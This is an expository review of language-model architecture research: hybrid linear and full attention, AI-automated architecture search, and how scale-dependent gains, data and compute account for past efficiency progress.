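A hybrid model uses linear attention or state-space layers for most of its depth and full attention in the rest. The linear attention or state-space layers need less compute and carry a running summary of the input, while the full-attention layers can still look up an exact detail from far back. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that the linear layers also help build the query that full attention uses for the lookup.

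Hybrid models now commonly use three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses this ratio, according to *Does the Mixer Matter* (2026), and so does the later Qwen3.5. Moonshot AI chose the same ratio after training small hybrids with equal compute and measuring their perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) on text unlike the training data.

| Linear layers per full-attention layer | Perplexity |
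|---|---|
| 0 (full attention only) | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

Going from full attention to the best hybrid lowers the loss by only about 0.02. A ratio of one to one does almost as well as three to one but is less efficient to run.

*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best controlled comparison of a hybrid with full attention. It compares three models trained with the same recipe on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, each with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. One model uses latent attention in every layer. The other two are three-to-one hybrids, one with Gated DeltaNet as the linear part and the other with Kimi Delta Attention.

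| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| MATH | 54.7 | 54.1 | 54.7 |
| EvalPlus (coding) | 59.5 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
| RULER (retrieval from long texts) | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| MRCR (recall from long conversations) | 22.6 | 23.9 | 29.6 |
| LongBench v2 (reasoning over long texts) | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
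| Frames (questions that combine several sources) | 60.5 | 58.7 | 58.8 |

Kimi Linear won most of the comparisons and averaged 54.5 across the long-text tests, against 52.2 for full attention. It also improved faster during reinforcement learning on mathematics. With a million tokens of context, it needs up to 75 percent less cache and generates text up to six times as fast. But the two take about the same time to read prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, so users with short requests would notice little difference.

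By the 6ND rule, each of these models took about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, roughly 1/1,500 of the compute used for the largest Llama 3. Moonshot AI then used the same attention layer in Kimi K3, which has 69 linear and 24 full-attention layers. According to SGLang, K3's cache takes 27 kilobytes per token, plus a small memory of fixed size. When Moonshot released K3 in July 2026, the model ranked behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own tests, so a hybrid can come close to the frontier. Nobody has trained a version of K3 with full attention, so it is unknown whether that would have been better or worse. Moonshot estimates that K3 uses training compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but that gain comes from the new attention together with sparser experts, better data and other changes.

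Nvidia's hybrids keep even less attention. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes models made up mostly of Mamba-2 and mixture-of-experts layers, with a few attention layers. Nvidia stresses their throughput, the number of tokens a chip can produce per second. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports accuracy comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-122B, which are similar in size, at up to 2.2 and 7.5 times their respective throughput for long answers to 8,000-token prompts. The larger model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), with 55 billion active parameters out of 550 billion, matches other leading open models at five times their throughput.

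These comparisons are between finished products, so they are weaker evidence about architecture than Moonshot's experiment. Qwen3.5 is itself a hybrid, so the 7.5-fold gap can't come simply from replacing full attention. Number formats also affect throughput. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), switching the same model from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers raised throughput 2.43-fold.

### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

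MiniMax used a hybrid before most of its competitors. Its MiniMax-Text-01 combined full attention with Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention without the delta rule. For M2, the company returned to full attention in every layer. The pretraining lead, Haohai Sun, explained in a blog post that no efficient attention variant had reliably matched full attention across reasoning, coding and agent tasks, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) later confirmed this.

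In early results, the hybrid scored as well as full attention on the standard tests of the time, including MMLU and MATH. At a larger scale, it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, where the answer to one lookup determines what to look up next. According to Sun, in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, the team devised new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but could not tell whether the fix would hold at still larger scale or whether other weaknesses remained. Measuring performance reliably on harder tasks also takes far more compute, which reduces the savings that made the hybrid attractive.

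Another obstacle was achieving linear attention's savings in computation in practice. In theory, it needs less than full attention after a few thousand tokens. But Sun points out that existing software often leaves chips waiting for data, that linear attention is more sensitive to rounding errors, and that providers need ways to reuse stored work when many requests begin with the same text. Sun considers all of these problems solvable.

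MiniMax also tried sliding windows. It took models that had begun training with full attention, switched some of the attention to windows, and continued training for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. Every variant got worse at retrieval and multi-hop reasoning. By contrast, Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) finds that a hybrid with a window of 128 tokens beat full attention on difficult mathematics, coding and science questions. The hybrid needed an "attention sink", an extra softmax term that lets a head give almost no weight to any token, and general performance fell noticeably without it.

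Sun rules out missing attention sinks as the cause of MiniMax's failure and attributes it to the late switch to window attention, because heads that search the whole text form early in pretraining and hardly change with further training. If that is right, MiniMax's window experiments show that converting a model midway is risky, but they aren't evidence against hybrids like Kimi Linear, which use layers that need less compute from the start. DeepSeek likewise trained V4.1-Flash with sparse attention from the beginning.

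The weakness in multi-hop reasoning is harder to dismiss. Kimi Linear scored lower than full attention on LongBench v2 and Frames, the long-text tests that most require combining separate pieces of information, though by less than two points. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) proves that for chained lookups, such as finding a book's author on one page and that author's birthplace on another, a block with a single full-attention layer needs a capacity that grows at least with the square root of text length. A text 100 times longer needs at least ten times the capacity, however many recurrent layers the block contains. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) similarly concludes that even exponentially more linear layers add little. These proofs don't rule out models like Kimi K3, which has 24 full-attention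 layers and can chain several lookups, but they suggest that developers can't keep removing full-attention layers without weakening multi-hop reasoning.

MiniMax has since changed course again. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reported in May 2026 that the company's next model would use sparse attention and respond up to 15.6 times faster.

### Designs further from the transformer

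A text diffusion model starts with a passage of blanks, predicts all of them at once, keeps the predictions it is most confident about and repeats the process with the rest. It might write 1,000 tokens in 50 passes, whereas a model that writes one token at a time needs 1,000. Each pass has to process the whole passage, so the total arithmetic can be greater, but chips can do much of it in parallel. Dubach reports in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* that Google's Gemini Diffusion reached 1,479 tokens per second, and that LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, matched the Llama 3 model of the same size. LLaDA also beat GPT-4o at tasks that require recalling text in reverse, where left-to-right training is a handicap. LLaDA still uses a transformer, one that can look at tokens on both sides of a blank, so diffusion is an alternative to left-to-right writing more than to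 attention.

Looped networks pass each token through the same layers several times. Ten layers run three times use as much compute as 30 layers but need memory for the parameters of only ten. *Does the Mixer Matter* cites a study in which looped transformers beat ordinary ones with the same number of parameters, but closed only about 34 to 50 percent of the gap to ordinary transformers that used the same compute. Looping helps when memory is scarce. Otherwise, a developer gets more from the same compute by giving each layer its own parameters.

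Some researchers want models to reason in internal states instead of words. A reasoning model normally writes down each step as tokens, and a token from a list of 128,000 can carry at most 17 bits of information. The model chooses each token from a vector of thousands of numbers, and most of the vector's content is lost in the process. A model that passed vectors from step to step could keep more of that content, but people couldn't read its reasoning. The company Pathway published such a system, BDH-CQ, in August 2026. According to Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*, its developers say it costs up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model. They tested it on ARC-AGI, a 2019 set of visual puzzles about patterns and shapes. Success on these puzzles doesn't show that the method works for general language tasks.

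### Architectures designed by AI

There are very many possible update rules, gates and layer combinations, and researchers have begun to leave part of the search to AI. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu et al., 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a system that uses language models to propose a linear-attention design, write the code, train the network and analyse the results before the next attempt. It ran 1,773 experiments on networks of 20 million parameters, each trained on a billion tokens, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet, the basic delta-rule network. The team retested about 150 at 340 million parameters, counted 105 as state of the art, and then trained five of those at 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. The project took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

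The gains were small. Averaged over 14 tests, the best of the five designs scored 52.01 percent, against 51.04 for DeltaNet and 51.38 for Mamba-2. The weakest scored 51.11, below Mamba-2. On six tests not used in the search, the five designs beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.29 points. Some of this may be noise. Gated DeltaNet, which later work treats as an improvement on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points lower than DeltaNet in the same comparison, mostly because of one yes-or-no reading test. The main results include no full-attention model. When a language model sorted the system's ideas by origin, it traced about half to published human research that the team had supplied.

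A newer project, described in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026), needed far fewer attempts. It gave 16 agents running on GPT-6 Astra backgrounds in different scientific fields and allowed them 80 rounds of research. The agents started from Gated DeltaNet-2, a recent human design, and tested 63 designs at 150 million parameters. Their best design adds a vector alongside the layer's memory matrix. The vector stores context that is useful whatever the query, so the matrix has to learn only what is left over.

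At 1.3 billion parameters and equal compute, this design beat Gated DeltaNet-2 in every category. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 15.74, compared with 16.05 for Gated DeltaNet-2, again a difference of about 0.02 in loss. Its common-sense accuracy was 54.5 percent, compared with 52.7. But its lead in synthetic retrieval tests was only 0.4 points, down from 4.0 at the smaller size.

The choice of goal affected what the agents found. When Liu's team repeated the search with perplexity as the only target, the winning design predicted the last words of story passages much better than the original winner but did worse at retrieval and common-sense questions. Few tokens depend on retrieval, so retrieval ability barely affects the average loss that perplexity measures, and a search guided by that loss does little to select for it.

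## Why an architecture's advantage depends on the amount of compute

An architecture's lead over its rivals can shrink or grow with more training compute. For example, the best design that Liu's agents found lost most of its lead in retrieval tests when the team trained larger networks. The transformer's lead over the networks it replaced grew with compute, and that growth may account for most of the measured progress in training methods between 2012 and 2023.

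### Two lines with different slopes

The compute-equivalent gain f(C) can grow with C, the old method's compute. Suppose two designs reach the same loss with 10¹⁸ FLOP, but each halving of the reducible loss (the part above the floor) takes 1,000 times more compute with the old design and 100 times more with the new one.

| Reducible loss | Compute, old design | Compute, new design | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
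| Starting level | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁸ | 1 |
| Half | 10²¹ | 10²⁰ | 10 |
| A quarter | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 100 |

The new design is the same in every row, so its gain rises from 1 to 100 only because developers train with more compute.

On a graph of loss against compute with logarithmic axes, each design is a straight line sloping downwards, and the new design's gain is the horizontal distance between its line and the old one. If the lines are parallel, this distance is constant, so one small experiment would be enough to measure the gain at every scale. If the new design's line is steeper, the distance keeps growing as compute increases.

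In symbols, let the reducible loss be a/C^p for the old design and b/C^q for the new one. Setting a/C^p equal to b/(C/f)^q and solving for f gives:

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q)

If p and q are equal, C cancels out and the gain is constant. If q is larger, the gain grows with C, so the improvement is scale-dependent.

### What small improvements add up to

Gundlach and colleagues studied which inventions had made training more efficient between 2012 and 2023, a gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated at 22,000-fold. They began with ablations, experiments that remove one improvement from a modern model and measure how much more compute it then needs to reach a target loss. They used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and a target loss of 5.3, the lowest that all the altered versions could reach, and retuned the learning rate each time.

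| Improvement | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising before attention instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of the older layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| A different learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

(Normalisation keeps the vectors inside the network at a steady size. The optimizer is the rule for adjusting parameters, position encoding supplies the order of the tokens, and the activation function is the non-linear step in the feed-forward network.)

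Together, these improvements gave a smaller gain than the product of their separate gains. The team built a "Retro Transformer" with the old activation function, normalisation, position encoding and schedule. The modern version was 1.33 times as efficient as this one, whereas the product of the separate gains was 3.55. Over the whole path from the networks used before transformers to a modern transformer, the measured gain was 7.9 and the product of the separate gains was 21.7.

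The team attributes this to how well the parts of a network suit one another. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than in a Model T, so testing it in the modern car would exaggerate how much engines have improved. The combined figures are rough. They come from lines fitted to many training runs, and comparing individual runs instead gives 2.7 for the Retro Transformer and 5.9 for the whole path.

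Either way, ten years of inventions seem to yield less than a tenfold gain in a model this small. Adding generous estimates for the inventions the team didn't test brings the total gain to less than 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

### From LSTM to transformer

Most of the missing gain appears when compute rises. The team compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the recurrent networks that dominated language modelling before 2017. An LSTM uses learned gates to decide what to keep in a memory of fixed size. The team trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes on the same web text and fitted a line to the best results:

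transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2/C^0.093

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7/C^0.067

By these fits, a transformer needs about 1,700 times more compute to halve its reducible loss and an LSTM about 31,000 times more, even though their exponents look similar. Putting the exponents into the formula for f(C) gives a gain proportional to C^0.28, so the gain grows about 1.9-fold with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 7.9-fold gain at a loss of 5.3, which a transformer reaches with roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP. The gain rises to 29-fold with more compute, and to about 77-fold if one extrapolates the fitted lines.

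The later refinements barely changed the scaling exponent, which is 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Swapping optimizers also made little difference. The team therefore treats these refinements as constant factors. That is a judgment call, because a gap of 0.004, if real, would nearly double their gain between 10¹⁶ and 10²² FLOP.

### The switch from Kaplan's recipe to Hoffmann's

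A second scale-dependent improvement came from dividing compute differently between model size and training text, rather than from a new architecture. Developers who switched from Kaplan's recipe to Hoffmann's trained smaller models on more text. Gundlach and colleagues derive the gain by assuming Hoffmann's loss formula is correct and calculating how much compute Kaplan's recipe wastes. Their formula gives the following values.

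| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from switching to Hoffmann's recipe |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.1 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |

The two recipes nearly agree in the middle of the range, which includes the scales Kaplan's team tested, so small experiments gave little sign that they would diverge at larger scales. At 10²⁴ FLOP, Kaplan's recipe gives a 1.2-trillion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens, while Hoffmann's rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives about 90 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens.

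The larger values depend on the constants in the loss formula, and the team used Hoffmann's original ones. With the corrected constants from Besiroglu's team, the same calculation gives about 2.4 instead of 3.7, and about 8 instead of 18. The gain still grows with compute, but less steeply.

### How the total breaks down

For the compute that leading developers were using in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate the total gain since 2012 as:

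352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

The factor of 352 is the gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers scaled by Kaplan's recipe, and the factor of 3.7 is the gain from Hoffmann's recipe. The remaining factor of 2.6 covers everything the team treats as independent of scale. It is close to the combined gain from the refinements missing from the Retro Transformer (1.33) and mixture of experts (2), multiplied together. On a logarithmic scale, where gains add instead of multiplying, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of the total.

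Many commentators quote different totals because the team revised its paper in November 2026. Earlier versions gave 6,930 for 2012 to 2023 and 21,400 for progress up to 2025. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the first figure, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the second. The scale-independent part was a factor of about 2.6 in the earlier version too, which is only 9 percent a year over eleven years.

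The total is also very sensitive to the slopes. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 percent larger or smaller, with the lines still passing through the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total could range from 485 to 35,860. But the two scale-dependent changes still supplied most of the gain in each of these variations.

### Progress compared with what?

Suppose a company trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year and changes only the compute, which grows 4.2-fold a year, as it has for leading models. The model's efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows with compute, so the company's efficiency would appear to improve by 63 percent a year if LSTMs were the baseline. But the model would be twice as efficient as an ordinary dense transformer, which uses every parameter for every token, in every year, so measuring against that baseline would show no progress.

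Both calculations, which come from Gundlach and colleagues, are correct. In this example, researchers have found no better methods since the first year, but a forecaster who sees steady growth of 63 percent might conclude that they keep finding them and will go on doing so. A yearly rate of software progress therefore means little without the reference model and the amount of compute. It also can't show by itself how fast methods would improve if compute stopped growing.

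### How far to trust the LSTM comparison

The experiments were small. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM about 20 million, and the final runs took three days on eight older chips. All the models read text in stretches of 128 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph, so the transformers could make little use of attention's ability to reach far back. With longer stretches, the gap between transformers and LSTMs might have been different even at the same compute.

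Epoch AI objects mainly to the extrapolation. The largest runs in the experiments used around 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the LSTM runs used less, while the 2023 total applies to models trained with about 10²². Nobody has trained an old-style LSTM with nearly that much compute. The lines fit the measured points very closely, but those points cover a short range, and the slopes may change over the next four or five orders of magnitude.

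Uneven tuning may also affect the comparison, since developers have spent years finding good settings for large transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach's team did search for the best learning rate at each size. It also tried two layers instead of one, which was worse, and found that removing dropout, a technique against overfitting, lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Such a large change from one setting suggests that others could matter too. The team concedes that better settings might narrow the gap or even change the slope.

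Comparisons of optimizers show how much a poorly tuned baseline can distort results. Moonshot AI reported that Muon, a newer optimizer, was twice as efficient as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) points out that Moonshot had run AdamW at an unusually low learning rate, and that a higher one works better. In the public training contest where Muon first appeared, its gain was only a factor of 1.3.

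Recurrence itself does not seem to be the reason the old LSTMs scaled badly. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared dense transformers with the xLSTM, a modern recurrent network that can be trained in parallel. They trained 672 models with up to 7 billion parameters, using between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. The xLSTM had the lower loss at every level of compute.

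The likely reason is that recurrence takes less compute than attention, which leaves more for the rest of the network. Beck and colleagues plotted the loss of the best models against their size, and both kinds fell close to a single line, but the same compute could train a larger xLSTM than transformer. The comparison may favour the xLSTM, since both kinds of network used a training recipe developed for it, and loss is a poor measure of exact recall, the usual weakness of recurrent networks. Still, the experiment is much larger than the one with LSTMs. It does not contradict the historical claim about the switch to transformers, but it is evidence against the idea that a network needs attention to scale well.

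### Mixture of experts at different scales

The factor of 2 for mixture of experts is probably too low for current models. Gundlach and colleagues took it from earlier publications and did not test it, because these networks are hard to train well at tiny sizes. Studies that varied the amount of compute have found larger gains, which increase with compute.

*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 100 experiments on models of up to 3.7 billion parameters. Krajewski and colleagues split the experts into smaller ones and routed each token to more of them, which allowed more combinations of experts while keeping the compute per token about the same. According to their fitted formula, a model trained this way with 10²⁰ FLOP matches a dense transformer trained with 20 times as much compute. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the dense transformer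 would need more than 40 times as much, though this figure is extrapolated far beyond their experiments.

This reversed a 2022 result by Clark and colleagues, who had concluded that the advantage of a mixture of experts shrinks as models grow, and that dense transformers would perform better above a trillion parameters. But they had trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens. A mixture of experts needs longer training before its advantage appears, so the largest models were badly undertrained. When Krajewski and colleagues increased the amount of text with model size, the advantage grew with scale. How an advantage changes with compute can therefore depend on what else the experimenter holds fixed.

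The larger study, *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), comes from Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. The researchers trained over 300 models and found that the gain depends mainly on compute and on the share of experts active for each token. The gain grew as that share fell, down to 0.8 percent, the lowest tested. Making the experts smaller helped only up to a point. For a model with about 3 percent of its experts active, their formula predicts a more than sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP.

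The team then checked the prediction by training a mixture of experts with 0.85 billion active parameters out of 17.5 billion, and a dense transformer with 6.1 billion parameters, on the same trillion tokens. The dense model used about seven times as much compute, yet the mixture of experts finished with a lower loss and did slightly better on tests. This is stronger evidence than the factor of 20, because both models were trained at close to the scale in question.

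The two studies used different proportions of active experts and different lengths of training, so neither 7 nor 20 is the gain from mixture of experts in general. Their estimates of how the gain grows with compute are closer. With ten times the compute, the gain rises by about 25 percent in Tian and colleagues' formula and about 15 percent in Krajewski and colleagues' formula. Both increases are far smaller than the 1.9-fold growth of the transformer's lead over the LSTM. For some designs the gain might not grow at all, because *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law and not its exponents.

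Replacing the factor of 2 with 7 would raise the 2023 total from 3,360 to about 12,000. But Gundlach's team notes that better recipes for scaling the number of experts fall outside the years it studied, so some of the difference comes from later progress. If the gain from mixture of experts rises with compute, the hypothetical company that never changes its design also shows measured progress of roughly 10 to 15 percent a year against dense transformers, instead of zero.

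### Finding an architecture that scales better

A new design may show little advantage in a small model. Suppose its gain is 1.2 at 10¹⁸ FLOP, which a slightly better learning rate for the old design could cancel. If the gain then grew as fast as the transformer's did over the LSTM, it would be above 50 at 10²⁴ FLOP. A new design can even be worse at small scale. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) describes an optimizer, ADANA, that is less efficient than Muon in short training runs but improves faster as runs get longer and eventually catches up.

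An advantage seen at low compute can also shrink or reverse at higher compute. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that Muon's advantage over AdamW in pretraining loss shrank as models grew, with tokens per parameter held fixed. Forethought cites a similar finding that filtering the training text helped at low compute but hurt at high compute.

Researchers therefore have to compare designs at several scales and estimate the slopes, and the largest runs use most of the compute. The 672 models that Beck and colleagues trained took 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP in total, about as much as OpenAI used for GPT-3. All of that went into comparing two designs, and the largest run still used less than 1/400 of the compute used to train the largest Llama 3. Researchers searching through dozens of candidates have to discard most of them on much weaker evidence.

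Some methods only work on models that are already capable. Reinforcement learning, for example, can only strengthen successes if the model sometimes succeeds. Epoch AI suggests that training with human feedback and training to reason would probably have been a waste of time on models as small as GPT-2, but they became very important for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Forethought is more optimistic about discovery and argues that scale-dependent improvements become easier to detect as compute grows. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would have beaten an LSTM so clearly at current scales that its discoverers would have needed little tuning or good judgment to notice. Larger experiments would then reveal improvements that researchers could not have detected in small ones, however clever they were.

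The historical record might exaggerate how much good ideas depend on scale, though. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the need for more training compute among the possible bottlenecks for AI research, but also points out that developers were rapidly scaling up throughout this period. They therefore had good reason to look for methods that work well in very large runs. If their compute had been fixed, they might have looked for ways to get more out of it, and nobody knows how many they would have found.

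## How much past progress came from compute, data and model design

Extra compute seems to have contributed more to past progress than better software did, and within software, better data seems to have contributed more than better model design. The evidence for both claims is indirect, because developers usually change compute, data and model design at the same time. Researchers either analyze existing models statistically or retrain old designs at small scale.

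### The eight-month halving time

Most forecasts begin with *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. They gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicted standard collections of English text. They then fitted Hoffmann's loss formula with an allowance for progress over time:

loss = A/(N × e^(at))^α + B/(D × e^(bt))^β

Here t is the number of years since the start, and a and b are yearly rates of progress. A later model performs as if it had more parameters and more text than it does. The team left out the floor, E, because they couldn't estimate it reliably from the data. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the two rates add up to a single rate for compute, about 0.99. Each year, a given amount of compute therefore became as effective as e^0.99, or about 2.7, times as much had been the year before. Equivalently, the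 compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months.

The 95 percent confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months. The conference version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a 90 percent interval of about 2 to 22 months, which means the yearly gain could be anywhere from a factor of 1.46 to a factor of 64.

The team extrapolated from 2014 to 2023 to get the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Gundlach's team later tried to explain. Compute grew about a million-fold in the same period. The team also estimated how much each factor lowered the loss, averaging over the orders in which the factors could be introduced, and attributed 60 to 95 percent of the improvement to scaling. Efficiency accounted for 41 percent of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, but only 7 percent of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3.

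The team warned against taking the 22,000 figure literally, since no comparison in its data showed a gain even half that large. The method also can't separate better algorithms from better data, because both reduce the amount of text a model needs.

### Whitfill's objection

The formula treats all developers in a given year as equally good. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers decide how much to scale after seeing how good their methods are, which can bias the result in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also collect the most text, the benefit of their methods is counted as a benefit of the text, and the estimate of progress over time is too low. The estimate can also be too high. For example, a developer with superior methods may stop at a moderate amount of text because its model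 already leads, which makes extra text appear to achieve little and leaves too much of the improvement attributed to the passage of time.

Some evidence favours the second case. In controlled experiments that keep the methods the same, the exponent for training text is about 0.37, while Ho's team estimated about 0.04. The yearly rate of progress is a time coefficient divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. Dividing the whole rate of 0.99 by nine would reduce the yearly gain from 170 percent to 12 percent.

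Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the exponents could differ for many other reasons. In a simulation with a true rate of 45 percent a year, moderate correlations between methods and scale produced estimates from 16.5 to 93 percent. In Epoch AI's essay on software progress, Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Experiments that fix the methods and the compute avoid the problem.

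### Better data or better models

Beren Millidge argues that most so-called algorithmic progress is progress in data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes this mainly to Qwen3's larger training set, which is full of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Stronger models can supply some of this data through distillation. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages and may know more about subjects that aren't tested, such as old internet forums. Millidge suggested training old and new designs on both old and new data to see where the gains come from.

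Two researchers published an experiment much like this in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they chose one published model recipe and one public dataset, then trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and differed in optimizer, normalisation and position encoding, among other things. The oldest dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on far more of the web and uses a trained classifier to select text likely to improve a model. Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so the researchers scored every model on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

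| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain over six years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better data only | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Better model recipe only | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both together | about 15 | 1.57 |

Multiplying the separate gains would give 44, about three times the joint gain, even though the effects on scores nearly add up. At a fixed budget of 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, giving each recipe and each dataset its own fixed number of points accounts for 88 percent of the variation in scores.

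But when the benchmark gains from two improvements add, their compute savings don't necessarily multiply. An improvement's compute saving is the factor by which compute can be cut before the improved model falls back to the old score. Suppose the first tenfold cut lowers the score by 6 points and the next lowers it by another 18. Better data worth 6 points then saves a factor of 10, and a better recipe worth 3 points saves a factor of about 3.2. Together they are worth 9 points, which offsets the first tenfold cut but only a sixth of the second. The combined saving is therefore about 15-fold, not the 32-fold given by multiplying the two. The improvements may also be worth fewer points in smaller runs.

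Data's share of the joint gain therefore depends on which change comes first. If the data improves first, it contributes a factor of 12 and the recipe adds a factor of 1.25. If the recipe improves first, it contributes a factor of 3.7 and the data adds a factor of about 4. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for 52 to 92 percent of the gain, which is more than the recipe's share in either order.

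The researchers doubt the result means model design is unimportant. They think it mainly helped by making larger training runs possible. Better normalisation keeps long runs stable, while mixture of experts and more efficient attention limit the compute and memory needed. An experiment in which every run is small captures little of this benefit.

Careful filtering may also matter less at large scale. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP trains a model with about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens, so a developer can discard nearly all the available text. A leading model needs tens of trillions of tokens, and strict filtering would leave so little text that training would have to repeat it many times. Most of the datasets also came from the same collection of web pages, which developers can't keep refining forever.

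A much larger experiment supports the same conclusion. For *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the Russian company Yandex trained four versions of a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters on 2 trillion tokens each. Each run used about 3.6 × 10²² FLOP, 3,600 times the limit in the other experiment. New data improved all 13 results and raised the average score from 63.03 to 66.95 percent. A new architecture then raised the average to 68.61 percent, and new hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, raised it to 69.12 percent. However, Yandex made the changes in only one order, and its baseline was a modern hybrid that already included most of the architectural progress since 2019.

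Ho's 22,000-fold estimate concerns loss on fixed texts, so these gains are not a share of it. Data chosen to help with exam questions might barely affect that loss. When Yandex ranked models by their loss on held-out training text, the ranking had only 42 percent agreement with a ranking by benchmark score. Agreement was 93 percent when it used loss on selected benchmark data instead. Gundlach and colleagues also measured loss and did not test datasets, but they cite a study that found a tenfold gain from one newly filtered collection. Most older web collections in that study were within a factor of three of each other.

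### Compute and "secret sauce"

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked how much of the difference between models comes from methods that particular companies keep to themselves. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted this equation:

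ln(p/(1 − p)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model

Here p is the score corrected for guessing. The left side, the log-odds, keeps predicted scores between 0 and 100 percent. The period term covers progress that all developers share, the developer term covers a company's lasting advantage, and the model term covers whatever remains.

Adding a bonus of x to the right side of the equation has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(x/0.79). Models from the last period, mid-2024 to early 2025, had a bonus of 0.69 over those from the first, so shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 7.5. All of this progress appeared between the first and second of the three periods, so it is poor evidence of a smooth yearly trend.

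The best model of the first period, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, scored 30.2 percent. The best model of the last period, GPT-4.5, scored 84.6 percent with an estimated 5,000 times the compute. The improvement was 2.5 in log-odds, to which compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer's advantage 0.3, while the model term subtracted 1.3. The team concludes that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier.

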